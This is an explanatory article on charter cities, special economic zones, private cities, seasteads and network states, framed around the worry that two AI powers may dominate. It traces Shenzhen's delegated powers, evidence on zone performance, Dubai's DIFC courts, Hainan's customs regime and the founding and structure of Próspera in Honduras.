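# Charter cities, special economic zones and seasteads as places to move to when a few AI powers dominate

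## What are these new jurisdictions, and why would AI make people want them?

A jurisdiction is an area in which one authority makes and enforces the rules. Over the past half century, governments, economists, property developers and internet entrepreneurs have proposed new kinds: special economic zones, charter cities, private cities, seasteads and network states. Governments have opened thousands of special economic zones, but the other four exist mostly as proposals and a few contested attempts. The best known is Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán. Backers of these jurisdictions have had different goals, including growth in poor countries, lower taxes and looser medical rules. Now that a few states and their companies hold the strongest artificial intelligence, some people also want to live somewhere that those states and companies do not run.

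### Five forms and what each controls

A special economic zone is an area of a country where the state applies different rules on tax, customs, business or courts. UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, counted about 5,400 of them in 147 economies for its *World Investment Report 2019*, up from about 4,000 five years earlier. Most offer tax breaks and relief from import duties, often with lighter regulation. Their names vary, and François Bost notes in *Special economic zones* that "free zone" was the popular term until that report.

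A charter city is a new city on largely empty land, with its own charter granted by the host state. (The host state is the recognised state on whose territory, or under whose flag, a new jurisdiction sits.) *Introduction to Charter Cities* (Mason and Lutter, 2020) describes the version promoted by the Charter Cities Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2017. Ideally, the host state hands over all authority except over criminal law, international treaties and the constitution, and the city writes its own rules on business registration, tax administration, labour and dispute resolution. Mason and Lutter concede that the first charter cities will probably get less authority than this. A charter city is broader in scope than a special economic zone. According to the Charter Cities Institute (2021), it needs the power to reform all of administration and regulation, enough land to grow, and a mixed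 economy.

In a private city, a company does the job of the city government. *Free Private Cities* (2023), by the German entrepreneur Titus Gebel, describes an "Operator" that sells residents protection of life, liberty and property for a fixed yearly fee, with no taxes. Each resident signs a contract that neither side can alter alone, takes disputes with the company to outside arbitrators, and may leave at any time. The company decides whom to admit. The city would have its own customs regime and security forces, but it would first need an agreement with an existing state, because states already control all the land. Gebel expects some states to agree in return for jobs, investment and a share of the profits.

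A seastead is a permanent settlement at sea meant to have some political autonomy. The Seasteading Institute's *Who We Are* has the looser phrase "any measure of political autonomy", which leaves the amount open. The institute, a nonprofit based in California, looks to the ocean for the same reason that sends Gebel to a host state: the Seasteading Institute points out that buying an island would not help, since existing governments claim all land. The sea offers less of an escape than it seems to, however. A vessel has to fly the flag of an existing state to sail legally and without interference, a tie that CIMSEC's *Who Would Benefit Most from Seasteading?* traces to the institute's own 2012 report. (CIMSEC is a forum on maritime security.)

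A network state is an online community that plans to acquire land and gain recognition as a state from other states. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, quotes a similar definition in his review *What do I think about network states?* (2022).

The powers of these five kinds of jurisdiction fall into a rough order: customs and tax first, then business law, courts, police, and finally foreign relations. No single author has put all five on one scale.

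| Form | What the settlement would run | What stays with a recognised state |
|---|---|---|
| Special economic zone | Customs and tax concessions, some business rules | Police, foreign relations and, in most zones, the courts |
| Charter city, as Mason and Lutter describe it | Tax administration, business and labour law, dispute resolution | Criminal law, the constitution, treaties |
| Private city, as Gebel describes it | Tax, customs, business law, arbitration, security forces | Foreign relations, and whatever else the agreement reserves |
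| Seastead | Whatever the flag state tolerates on board | The flag, and with it the settlement's standing towards other states |
| Network state before recognition | Members' accounts, deposits and doors | Everything else, including crime |
| Network state after recognition | Potentially all of it, including police and foreign relations | Nothing, in principle |

In every row above the bottom one, a recognised state remains sovereign, meaning it keeps final legal authority. Mason and Lutter say this explicitly about their charter city, which could not pass laws that violate the host's constitution and would have to honour any investment treaty the host had signed. Gebel's definition allows a fully sovereign private city, but his way of creating one requires a host state's consent. Foreign relations are different in kind from the other powers. A government can delegate its power over customs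 to a city by passing a law, but other governments decide for themselves whether to recognise the city as a state.

Ambitions have shrunk accordingly. In *Network sovereignties are at least four different concepts in one category*, Buterin recalls that ten to twenty years earlier enthusiasts talked about outright sovereignty or, failing that, autonomy in everything except foreign policy. They found it very hard to persuade countries to give up so much, and most now ask for the particular exemption their project needs. Buterin also discusses the power to admit immigrants, which the scale leaves out. People escaping another country need permission to enter the new one before anything else. He proposes that communities negotiate with host states for a fixed number of immigration places and fill them with people they have vetted.

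### Romer's charter cities and Srinivasan's network state

The American economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities in 2009 as a way to help the poor. *Why the world needs charter cities* (Romer, 2009) begins with students who did their homework under airport lights because they had no electricity at home. Romer blamed a rule that made the power company sell below cost, which left it no reason to connect more homes. When the president tried to raise the price, the subsidized businesses and consumers protested, and the rule stayed. To avoid such deadlock, Romer proposed writing good rules into a charter, applying it to an uninhabited site large enough for a city, and letting people move in if they liked the terms. His models were Hong Kong under British administration and Shenzhen, which grew up in one of China's first special economic zones. Because investors may doubt a weak government's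 promises, he wanted a partner country to guarantee the charter. In his example, Canada would take over Guantánamo Bay from the United States and build a Hong Kong for Cuba there. Romer expected to be accused of colonialism and replied that colonial rule relied on coercion and condescension, whereas both leaders and residents would have a choice in his cities.

Who guarantees the charter turned out to matter more than the talk suggests. Brandon Fuller's *Charter Cities Basics* distinguishes the host that provides the land, the source country that people come from, and the guarantor that makes sure everyone respects the charter. One country can fill all three roles, as China did in Shenzhen. Romer's *Technologies, Rules, and Progress* (2010) likewise allows for a city manager who answers to the national government, with a foreign partnership as the alternative. Mason and Lutter rejected a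 foreign guarantor as neither desirable nor politically feasible, and proposed a partnership between the host state and a private developer. This made it easier to win support for the idea, but it left the host state making a promise that it is also best placed to break.

In his 2022 book *The Network State*, the American technology investor Balaji Srinivasan reverses Romer's order, in which land and rules come before people. He starts with people who share what he calls a "moral innovation", which could be as modest as a belief that sugar is bad. In the chapter *On Network States*, these people form a startup society online, learn to act together as a "network union", then pool money to buy homes, offices and shops in many countries, becoming a "network archipelago". They record a census on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common, to prove to outsiders how many members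 they have and how much income and property. If an existing government is impressed enough to recognise the archipelago, it becomes a network state. Srinivasan compares this to a startup company that grows until a stock exchange will list it. Members accept the rules by signing a "social smart contract", which lets administrators freeze a wrongdoer's deposit or lock them out of the community's buildings. The surrounding country handles physical crime until the community is recognised, which may take a long time.

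### Exit, voice and somewhere else to go

Each of these schemes offers people a way to leave a jurisdiction, or move their business out of it, instead of trying to change it from within. This is a form of exit, a term from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman wrote that someone unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice.

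Hirschman had said little about states in the book and returned to them in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978). He found support for exit in Montesquieu, who thought that the bill of exchange had forced princes to govern more wisely, because merchants could use it to send wealth abroad without a trace and princes could no longer seize it. Hirschman was less optimistic about exit in his own time, when the rich could move their money out whenever a government planned to tax their privileges, making reform costly or blocking it. Some people also had more means to leave than others. And where exit is easy, people put less effort into voice. In the nineteenth century, for example, many of the reformers and revolutionaries who might have made trouble in Europe emigrated to America.

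Governments sometimes try to keep people from leaving. When emigration alarmed Ireland in the 1950s, its politicians adopted an economic plan to give people reasons to stay. East Germany, facing a similar outflow, built the Berlin Wall in 1961.

The economist Charles Tiebout made a cleaner version of the argument in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Demand for public services is hard to measure because people have reason to understate how much they want a park or a school if others will pay for it. Tiebout argued that when many towns offer different mixtures of services and taxes, people reveal what they want by moving to the town that suits them. This is usually called "voting with their feet" (CSISS, *Charles M. Tiebout*). Tiebout called the model extreme. Its assumptions include full mobility, full knowledge of what every town offers, a large number of towns, and no need to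 live near a job (*Tiebout Model*).

All this reasoning assumes that people have somewhere else to go. Tiebout assumes a large number of towns. Hirschman's best examples of societies that relied on exit were small bands in the forests and savannahs of Brazil and Africa, which could split after a quarrel because there was empty, usable land around them. He added that these societies had proved no match for centralised ones that were harder to leave. Besides land, modern emigrants need a host state that will accept them, rules there that really differ from the ones they left, and enough distance that the old power cannot reach them. Where people lack such a place, Hirschman expected them to turn back to voice, as owners of capital do in the largest and most powerful countries because they feel they have nowhere else to put it.

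### The AI poles

Artificial intelligence bears on this assumption because so few states have the means to build the strongest systems. An AI model is a program that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of data, and a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Training a frontier model and running it for millions of users takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. The developer usually keeps the model on servers it controls and sells access over the internet, so it can refuse a customer, and its government can order it to. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run on their own machines, provided they have the chips. The developer cannot take those copies back.

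An AI pole is a state, together with the firms under its jurisdiction, that controls the strongest AI models and the computing power behind them. In late 2026 there are two, the United States and China. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the most capable models. Chinese companies are some way behind, but they make the best open-weight models. Other countries have AI developers and data centres, but none comes close to either pole. The definition groups firms with their state because companies must obey the government that has jurisdiction over them, and both governments have used this power. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and China requires developers to submit public chatbots for a security assessment.

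Some people look for new places to live because they worry that moving between ordinary countries may stop making much difference. If offices, schools, banks and police forces in most of the world came to run on models from two states, emigrants would find the same systems abroad, with the same rules built into them. Srinivasan described an early form of this. He predicted that anyone in American-controlled territory who crossed "the US establishment" would soon find their Google account frozen, and noted that the Chinese Communist Party could already do the same with WeChat accounts. He also expects robots to take over more and more physical policing. His usual answer to bad rule is that people can leave, but he admits that this works poorly against a company as hard to avoid as Google. Gebel, who was not writing about AI, thought a single world government an extreme danger to liberty because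 it would mean "no more exiles, no more comparison, no more choice", and a world dominated by two powers would be uncomfortably close to that. Staying to argue may not look much better, since a government that can use machines for its work and policing has less to fear from citizens who strike or refuse to serve. Some people also fear lock-in, in which one set of values or rulers becomes very hard to change for a very long time. For someone who finds these fears plausible, a small town with its own charter or a platform at sea could be worth having even if it were poor and remote, and worth founding soon, while host states still have autonomy to grant.

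## How much independence did Shenzhen and later zones really have?

Shenzhen was one of Romer's two models, and it remains the best evidence that a state can create a rich city by letting a small area live under different rules. But higher authorities always wrote Shenzhen's rules or gave it permission to write them. Between 1980 and 1992, the central government and Guangdong province gave the zone powers a few at a time, and authorities above the city could take back any of them.

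### How Shenzhen got its powers

In 1979 Beijing allowed Guangdong and Fujian, the coastal provinces most Chinese emigrants had come from, to adopt "special policies and flexible measures" in foreign trade, according to the archival note *China's Special Economic Zones and Open Coastal Cities*. In 1980 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes laws between the yearly sessions of China's parliament, approved zones in the Guangdong cities of Shenzhen, Zhuhai and Shantou.

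The National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Regulations on Special Economic Zones in Guangdong Province* (1980) gave investors favourable terms. A company in a zone paid 15 per cent tax on its profits, imported its machinery duty-free and could send its earnings abroad. It could also hire foreign managers and dismiss workers under the terms of their contracts, at a time when Chinese state firms usually employed people for life.

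The regulations changed much less about who governed. National law still applied except where the regulations provided otherwise, and the state still owned the land. A committee acting for the Guangdong government approved each investment, allocated land and kept order, and it ran Shenzhen directly. Companies had to sell their products abroad, and they needed the committee's approval and customs clearance to sell in the rest of China. The regulations took effect only after Guangdong's congress adopted them and the Standing Committee approved them, and nothing in them required either body to keep them.

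Unlike Romer's proposed charter cities, Shenzhen was not open to anyone who chose to move there. The regulations eased entry for foreigners, overseas Chinese and people from Hong Kong and Macao. Companies hired mainland workers through the zone's official labour company, or recruited them with the committee's consent.

The province also wrote the more detailed rules. In November 1981 Guangdong's congress passed five sets, on subjects such as wages, land, and entry and exit. *Current Hong Kong-China Economic Developments* (1981), a confidential monthly report, noted that they needed the Standing Committee's approval to take effect. The National People's Congress Standing Committee then passed a resolution authorising the congresses of Guangdong and Fujian to make economic regulations for their zones. Shenzhen still had no power to legislate.

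On 1 December 1987, before any law allowed it, Shenzhen auctioned the right to use a plot of land, the first public sale of its kind in the People's Republic. A local property company won the plot for 5.25 million yuan, according to the Shenzhen Municipal Government. China's constitution at the time barred anyone from selling or leasing land. Four weeks later, the Guangdong Provincial People's Congress' *Regulations of the Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Land Management* (1988) gave such sales some legal backing. The regulations made the right to use state land a "special commodity", as Zhu (1994) describes it, which the holder could transfer, bequeath or mortgage until the lease ran out. The National People's Congress amended the constitution to match on 12 April 1988.

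For more than four months the buyer held a right that the constitution forbade, and would have had a poor case if the National People's Congress had decided against the amendment. Chinese legal scholars later argued over whether to excuse "benign violations" of this kind. In practice, Shenzhen could act before the law allowed it, but only as long as lawmakers were willing to change the law afterward.

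On 1 July 1992 the Standing Committee gave Shenzhen the power to make laws for its own zone, according to a China Daily history of the city's legislation. The city has used it for real reforms. In 2013, for example, it separated company registration from approval to operate, and a year later it had 116 businesses for every 1,000 people, the highest density in China. But the power was only delegated. The law-making rules of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress (2001) list the Standing Committee's decision among the legal grounds for the city's authority. In the Legislation Law of 2000, the National People's Congress kept some subjects for national law, among them crimes, the courts and the basic systems of tax, customs and foreign trade. The same law lets a body that has delegated legislative power annul laws that exceed the mandate and, if necessary, withdraw the delegation.

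### Good rules or a good location?

Shenzhen is a poor test of what zone status adds, because a town next to Hong Kong might have boomed under many different rules once China had opened to trade at all. Economists have tried to estimate the effect of zone status from the hundreds of Chinese zones that followed.

Wang (2013), in *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones*, compared municipalities that created a zone in an early round with municipalities that the government chose later. Wang used difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed once the early one had its zones. This removes the effect of lasting advantages such as a natural harbour. The estimates would be biased if the early group was already growing faster, which is of some concern here because the early cities had better roads, ports, airports and telephone networks.

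Wang (2019) summarises this work in *Do Place-Based Policies Work?* and reports that a municipality's own zone raised foreign direct investment per person by 112 per cent on average, while zones in adjacent municipalities drew away 33 per cent. Wang concludes that the zones created more investment than they diverted. This seems right, though the gain for the country is smaller than 112 per cent and depends on how many neighbours each zone took business from. Wages rose by more than the local cost of living. Later zones did less good, probably because companies had many similar zones to choose from.

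*Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies* (Lu, Wang and Zhu, 2019) gets closer to the effect of the zone itself. It leaves out the early zones, because the government had picked those sites for their location, industry and skilled workers. It studies the 663 zones that provinces set up in 2006, using censuses of every manufacturing firm in China from 2004 and 2008, and compares 3,963 villages inside the new zones with 55,986 villages outside them in the same counties. After two years the zone villages had 58 per cent more capital, 35 per cent more jobs and 49 per cent more output than the others. Most of the difference came from new firms, and existing firms changed little.

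Lu and colleagues checked this result in two other ways. They compared areas within 1,000 metres of a zone's border on either side, where the land should be similar and only the policy differs. They also repeated the village comparison after leaving out villages within 2 kilometres of a zone, then 4, and so on up to 20, and found little sign that the zones had simply drawn activity away from nearby villages. Neither check can detect investors who would otherwise have built a factory several provinces away, and Wang concedes that some of the new firms may have come from such investors.

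Lu and colleagues also estimate the programme's net benefit at $15.62 billion over three years, after subtracting $6.98 billion in lost tax. Their calculation counts tax concessions as the main cost. But they note that cities mostly expropriated rural land below the market price to build such zones, so part of the gain may have come at farmers' expense.

For anyone who wants to found a new jurisdiction, the more important limitation of these estimates is that the zones had little independence. Firms got lower taxes, cheap land and easier loans, but a committee ran each zone on behalf of the government that had set it up and could adjust these concessions only within limits. The estimates are therefore strong evidence of what a generous industrial park can do in a country with weak property rights and bad infrastructure, but almost no evidence of what self-government can do.

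Zones outside China have had more modest results. Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong (2019), in *Toward economically dynamic special economic zones in emerging countries*, used satellite images of lights at night to estimate economic growth, since few zones publish comparable figures. They measured how much brighter 346 zones in 22 countries became between 2007 and 2012, and compared each with its country as a whole. Most zones grew at about the national rate, and growth tended to be fastest in the early years and then slow. *Special Economic Zones: An Operational Review of Their Impacts* (World Bank, 2017), which the same researchers worked on, describes the set-up in detail.

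Dividing by national growth removes the effect of a nationwide boom, but not the advantages of a good site, which the village comparisons try to remove. The team instead treated the site as one possible explanation among several and tested which were associated with growth. Cheap locations near a large city did well, especially in countries that already had some industry and easy access to rich markets. Larger zones did better than small ones. Tax breaks made only a marginal difference, and it hardly mattered whether the zone's regulator was independent, which is disappointing for people who hope that better institutions alone will fill an empty site.

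The Chinese and worldwide figures are more compatible than they seem. Lu and colleagues measured zones in their first two years, when growth is fastest, while many zones in the World Bank's sample were older. The World Bank also excluded zones larger than 1,000 hectares, because the light measure works badly for very large areas, and Shenzhen's original zone was more than thirty times that size. It left out zones that never took off too, so its average, if anything, overstates how well zones do.

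Governments have kept creating zones despite poor results. The number of zones grew from 79 in 1975 to about 5,400 in UNCTAD's 2019 report. More recently, UNCTAD's *New global alliance of special economic zones to boost development* reported that the alliance's founding members represent over 7,000 zones in 145 economies, with more than 100 million workers. This is a membership figure rather than a new census, so part of the increase may come from the different way of counting. In most of sub-Saharan Africa, zones have brought no significant rise in investment, exports or jobs, according to the IGC's *Doing Special Economic Zones right* (2019). However, Alsharif and Brenner (2026), in *Special economic zones and innovation in developing and emerging economies*, compared zones across several countries and found that they raised the number of patents. Yusuf (2023), in *It Is Time to Do Away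 with Special Economic Zones*, argues that governments should give zones up, but grants that they made sense in the 1960s, when tariffs were high and officials could not clear away all the red tape at once.

### Zones with their own courts

A promise of low taxes is worth less if the government that made it also runs the court that interprets it. Some states have therefore given a zone separate courts. The best-known example is the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a financial district in the United Arab Emirates. Its courts work in English and hear civil, commercial and employment cases. Companies with no connection to the district can also agree in writing to use them.

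The DIFC has its own statutes on business matters, and its judges apply common law, the judge-made law that began in England, to issues those statutes don't cover. The Dubai Media Office described a recent amendment that wrote this practice into the district's legislation. Parties can also agree to use another country's law. All of this depends on one article of the UAE government's *Federal Law No. (8) of 2004 on Financial Free Zones* (2004), which lifts federal civil and commercial law inside such zones and leaves every other federal law in force. In its own legislation on applicable law, the DIFC (2024) acknowledges that DIFC law can displace federal law "by virtue of Article 3" of that federal statute.

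The state keeps many powers over the zone. A federal decree creates the zone, and the federal cabinet sets its boundaries. Federal criminal law applies, including its money laundering rules, and federal inspectors may enter. Banks in the zone may not take deposits from the national market or deal in the national currency, and the zone may not do anything that breaches the country's treaties.

Dubai's ruler appoints the judges by decree on the recommendation of the DIFC's president, under the Supreme Legislation Committee in the Emirate of Dubai's *Law No. (2) of 2025 Concerning Dubai International Financial Centre Courts* (2025). He can remove a judge only for incapacity or misconduct, and only after an inquiry by a committee he sets up. The law requires judges to act independently and gives them immunity for what they do in office. They issue their judgments in the ruler's name and can refer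 crimes they come across to Dubai's attorney general. When a losing party's property lies outside the district, they need Dubai's ordinary courts to enforce the judgment, although those courts may not reopen the case.

Foreign companies use the DIFC courts willingly, so they evidently value what the courts offer. The arrangement works because Dubai wants their business and would lose it by pressuring the judges in an ordinary commercial dispute. But the ruler has changed the institutions themselves when it suited him. Decree No. 34 of 2021 abolished the body behind the DIFC's arbitration centre and moved its work to a rival centre in Dubai, which surprised many lawyers whose clients had named the old centre in their contracts. The 2025 law then replaced both of the 2004 statutes on which the courts were based, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid issues Law on the DIFC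 Courts*.

Others have copied the model. Abu Dhabi's financial district has common-law courts under the same federal law, and in 2018 Kazakhstan opened a court for its financial centre in Astana with senior British judges. Hiring foreign judges makes a biased ruling less likely, because they have reputations elsewhere to protect, but it does not help if the government closes the court.

### Hainan's customs border

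China's most ambitious current zone is Hainan, an island province about the size of Belgium. The National People's Congress made it a special economic zone in 1988, and in December 2025 China began treating the whole island as a separate customs area. Most kinds of goods now enter from abroad without duty, and the main customs check happens when they leave for the mainland. If a company on the island adds at least 30 per cent to the value of imported materials, it can sell the product on the mainland without paying the tariff.

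Hainan's customs line is a larger version of the one the 1980 regulations drew around Shenzhen, with an easier way across for manufacturers. National customs officers police it. The legal basis is similar too. The Hainan Free Trade Port Law, which the Standing Committee passed in 2021, lets the province's congress write rules on trade and investment, but the Standing Committee must first approve any rules on subjects reserved for national law. Hainan has no separate currency or courts like those Beijing let Hong Kong keep in 1997. Its residents gain cheaper imports and lower taxes, but they have no more say over censorship or policing than people in any other province.

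### Why Beijing kept the zones

Lu and colleagues offer a good account of why the Chinese zones survived even though the central government could have closed them at any time. Governments set them up in small areas and left policy elsewhere almost unchanged, so few people lost anything or had a reason to object. Powerful people kept their existing sources of income. Local officials wanted the zones to succeed because their careers depended on it. The leadership got foreign investment and could try out market reforms without committing the whole country to them.

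Chinese law sometimes makes the trial explicit. In 2014, the National People's Congress Standing Committee relaxed the approval rules for foreign investors in several free trade zones for three years. If the change worked, China would amend its national laws, and if it did not, the old rules would return. Either way, the zones would no longer have different rules from the rest of the country. Extending successful changes nationwide was good for China and presumably what the reformers wanted, but it does not help someone who hoped to live under different rules.

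The number of zones could rise or fall quickly with political favour. After Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, toured the south in 1992 to revive market reform, governments created 559 zones in eight years. Between 2003 and 2006 Beijing, alarmed at the loss of farmland, cut the number of development zones of all kinds from nearly 7,000 to about 1,600. Many of the zones had never had proper approval, and a local government that wanted to keep one could lobby for it but could not defend it in court.

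Shenzhen escaped such treatment because it was worth so much to the people who could have ended it. That has protected it for more than four decades. But a zone has this protection only while it stays useful to the government that some emigrants would be trying to get away from. Shenzhen and Hainan are both inside one of the two AI poles. And much of what made the early zones useful was cheap labour for export factories, and AI and robots may make that labour less valuable.

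## How was Próspera set up, and what was meant to protect it?

Beijing could have taken back Shenzhen's powers at any time. The founders of Próspera wanted powers that a government would find hard to take back. Between 2013 and 2021 Honduras gave them a constitutional amendment, a law that was difficult to repeal, a treaty clause and a contract, which together were supposed to fix the rules until at least 2064. Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants' Memorial* (2025) is the fullest account of these promises. It is the main written argument in a case that the developer and two related companies brought against Honduras after Congress repealed the law in 2022. It usefully quotes the legal texts at length, but the companies are seeking more than $10 billion, so they have a strong reason to make the promises sound firm and the project successful.

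### The model cities that came first

Próspera was set up under Honduras's second charter city scheme. The first began in early 2011, when Congress amended the constitution to allow Special Development Regions, or REDs (*Región Especial de Desarrollo*), which most Hondurans knew as "model cities". Each would have had a government separate from the central one. Paul Romer came up with the idea and promoted it in Honduras, and President Porfirio Lobo took it up. Lobo's delegation toured Songdo, a business district that South Korea built with private companies near Seoul's airport, and invited its developers to do the same in Honduras, but they declined because they were busy in Asia.

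Romer was supposed to help oversee the regions through a transparency commission. He left in September 2012, complaining that officials had signed an agreement with private developers without telling him. That month Gabriel Delgado, a Guatemalan entrepreneur who later co-founded Próspera, signed a memorandum with the government to develop a RED.

Neither of them got a city. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a hostile account of the zones, reports that opponents filed more than 50 constitutional challenges. A lawyers' association accused Lobo, the head of Congress and 126 deputies of treason. On 17 October 2012 the Supreme Court struck the scheme down. Four of the five judges in its Constitutional Chamber had concluded that the REDs violated national sovereignty and the country's form of government, and the full court agreed. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights,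 Lobo said the judges were "doing great harm to the country".

The ruling was relevant to later investors because the court annulled the REDs even though Congress had written them into the constitution. Honduras's constitution forbids amendments to a few of its articles, including those on national territory and the form of government, so an amendment can itself be unconstitutional.

In December 2012 Congress dismissed the four judges. The immediate dispute was over a law to purge the police of corruption, which the same judges had found unconstitutional. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights counted at least three other government laws that the chamber had struck down before the dismissal. The RED ruling was therefore probably one grievance among several, though Tercera Información presents the dismissal as revenge for it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in *Honduras Is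 Internationally Responsible for the Arbitrary Removal of Four Justices* (2024), held that Honduras had violated judicial independence.

Congress tried again within weeks. A constitutional amendment in Honduras needs two-thirds of all deputies in two successive yearly sessions, but each session begins on 25 January, so this safeguard need not delay an amendment by a year. The official gazette published the first vote on 24 January 2013 and the second on 20 March, less than two months later. In September Congress passed the organic law, which set out the details of a new legal form, the Zone for Employment and Economic Development, or ZEDE.

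Tercera Información describes the ZEDE as essentially the RED renamed. Honduran officials told Delgado that they had designed it to avoid the RED's constitutional problems. In May 2014 the Constitutional Chamber unanimously rejected a challenge to the ZEDE, reasoning that the zones remained an inalienable part of Honduras and that nobody had to live in one. It followed this ruling in two more cases that year. Investors could reasonably have considered the question settled, although Congress had dismissed four of the judges who struck down the RED, and a later government might appoint judges who would rule against the ZEDE.

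### Who governed a ZEDE, and what it could do

The organic law put the zones under a 21-member Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices (CAMP, its Spanish initials). The president appointed the first members in January 2014 and Congress ratified them. After that the committee filled its own vacancies, so a president who disliked the zones could not choose its members. According to Bloomberg Law's *Libertarian City Dream in Honduras Becomes $11 Billion Nightmare*, the members included three close associates of Juan Orlando Hernández, who had led Congress when it passed the law and was president from 2014 to 2022. They also included American conservatives and libertarians, among them the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist.

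CAMP appointed a Technical Secretary for each zone. The Technical Secretary had to be Honduran and served for seven years unless CAMP dismissed them. They issued the zone's rules, subject to CAMP's approval, and signed contracts on the zone's behalf. Candidates for the post were nominated by the inhabitants in populated areas and by the developer in thinly populated ones.

The zones had wide powers under the law.

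| Subject | What a ZEDE could do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Write its own rules, or copy them from other countries | The constitution, treaties and the organic law ranked higher |
| Courts | Have its own courts, using English-style common law, and require arbitration for contract and property disputes | Honduras's judiciary appointed the judges, from a list that CAMP proposed |
| Tax | Set a budget and collect its own taxes | Maximum rates, and 12 per cent of revenue went to national purposes, including the army |
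| Customs | Import goods free of national duties and run its own ports and airports | Goods had to move freely |
| Money | Use any convertible currency, set monetary policy and ignore national exchange controls | Capital had to move freely |
| Police | Run its own police, prosecutors, intelligence service and prisons | Honduran criminal law, unless Congress approved another code |
| Work and services | Run its own schools, health care and social security | Labour rights, and 90 per cent of workers had to be Honduran |

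Honduras kept defence, foreign relations, elections, identity documents and passports. That left a ZEDE with at least part of every power on the scale from customs to police, more than Mason and Lutter expected the first charter cities to get. Someone who moved to one would still have relied on Honduras's army and diplomats and, by default, been subject to its criminal law.

Próspera used fewer of these powers than the law offered. The Supreme Court created the special courts only in June 2021, more than three years after the zone's founding. In March 2021 the zone agreed to pay the national customs service to run a post inside it. Private disputes went by default to the Próspera Arbitration Center, which the developer had formed in 2019 with retired American judges. The center is now one of the three companies suing Honduras.

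### How a company came to run one

Erick Brimen, a Venezuelan-born American financier, founded the developer with Delgado in August 2017. They incorporated it in Delaware, and it later took the name Honduras Próspera Inc. Brimen's investment fund held 68 per cent, Delgado's company 29 per cent, and Tristan Monterroso, a pastor on Roatán with local contacts, 3 per cent.

The ZEDE law made it easy to start a small zone. The constitution required a local referendum and a vote in Congress before an area could become a ZEDE, unless its population density was below the rural average. The organic law had already opened all such low-density areas along the Caribbean coast and the Gulf of Fonseca to the regime, so an owner there only had to make a declaration before a notary and register the land with the zone. On 15 December 2017 the company bought 4.7 acres (about two hectares) beside the village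 of Crawfish Rock. After months of discussions with the founders, CAMP approved the company's formal application on 29 December, the day it was submitted.

The following June the company nominated Monterroso as Technical Secretary, and CAMP appointed him in August. This made him the state's highest official in the zone, responsible for supervising a company in which he was a shareholder, though he agreed to put his shares in a blind trust.

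The zone's charter, which CAMP also approved in 2018, created a nine-member council to make rules. Próspera ZEDE, the zone's own administration, lists Brimen as the council's secretary and says its members represent the developer, the landowners and the physical residents. The developer also owns land, so the first two groups overlap. Each resident signs an Agreement of Coexistence, much like the citizen's contract in Gebel's private city, and a contract with a service provider that the developer set up. The provider keeps the registers, collects taxes and oversees security. Its own contract can last up to 50 years.

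Próspera ZEDE, the zone's administration, describes this authority as "sovereign power delegated by residents" through their agreements. Honduras Próspera Inc., the developer, tells the arbitrators that the Honduran state delegated the powers and remained sovereign throughout. The developer's account describes the law better, because the agreements bound residents to the zone's rules, but only Honduras could exempt the zone from Honduran law.

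### Selling government and land

One of the two ways Honduras Próspera makes money is what it calls "governance as a service", in which the service provider does the work of a city government in return for fees and a share of the taxes. The charter caps total revenue at 7.5 per cent of the zone's output, and effective tax rates are about 5 per cent on personal income, 1 per cent on a business's gross income and 2.5 per cent on sales. fDi Intelligence's *Will 'prosperity zones' bring wider benefits to Honduras?* explains that an operator of this kind also shares some revenue with the host state.

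The company's second business is land. It buys land or takes options on it, brings it into the zone and expects it to rise in value because the zone's rules now apply. It also charges other developers for the right to build. Brimen expected land to multiply in value, as it had in Hong Kong and Singapore. This made the legal promises central to the business, because without the ZEDE law a hotel on Roatán would still be worth something but would lose the extra value the law gave it.

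The backers are mostly American. Bloomberg Law reports that Brimen set up nearly two dozen companies in the United States and the Cayman Islands to raise capital, and sought like-minded investors such as Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) describes a "startup city" financed by Silicon Valley magnates. Tercera Información names Thiel and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as leading figures behind the venture funds. If so, some of Próspera's money comes from the head of a leading AI company, which should matter to anyone who moves there for independence from the dominant AI powers. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, invested through its venture arm in January 2025.

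Medicine has become the zone's most distinctive industry. Próspera lets companies in regulated industries choose among several countries' rules or propose their own, which appeals to firms that want to offer treatments before American regulators approve them. One such firm, Unlimited Bio, developed a gene therapy there that the American television personality Khloé Kardashian received in 2025. In July 2026 the developer agreed to work on biotechnology with a subsidiary of Merck KGaA, a large German company, according to La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026). But agreements to cooperate are easy to sign, and the developer has signed many. In 2019 alone it planned a $15 million hospital with a Honduran medical group, got a letter of interest from the Marriott hotel chain and signed another with a company that wanted to race manned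 drones.

### How big is it?

By July 2025 the zone covered 1,027 acres (about four square kilometres) and had more than 300 active companies and other legal entities, according to Honduras Próspera Inc. Its territory has hardly grown since the repeal, as it already had 1,006 acres in January 2022. Nearly a third of the zone is a golf resort that the company had bought and added by that January. The company has also built an office building for up to 75 workers, a second set of offices and the first of several planned apartment towers. A private school had six children in 2021 and just over 30 a year later.

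The company puts its investment at $166.3 million, which is what it and its land company raised between 2017 and 2025, excluding $42.85 million that one put into the other. About $160 million was cash and the rest was property and cancelled debt. The total is a poor measure of how much has gone into Roatán itself, since it also covers staff, consultants and plans for projects that never went ahead.

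*Honduras Próspera* (Brimen, 2026) reports 2,399 residents in March 2026, but only 255 of them, about one in ten, are physical residents. Another 422 are e-residents, who register online and sign an agreement that lets them use the zone's legal system from elsewhere, and 1,722 are "limited" e-residents. In their 2017 plan, the founders foresaw a population in six figures.

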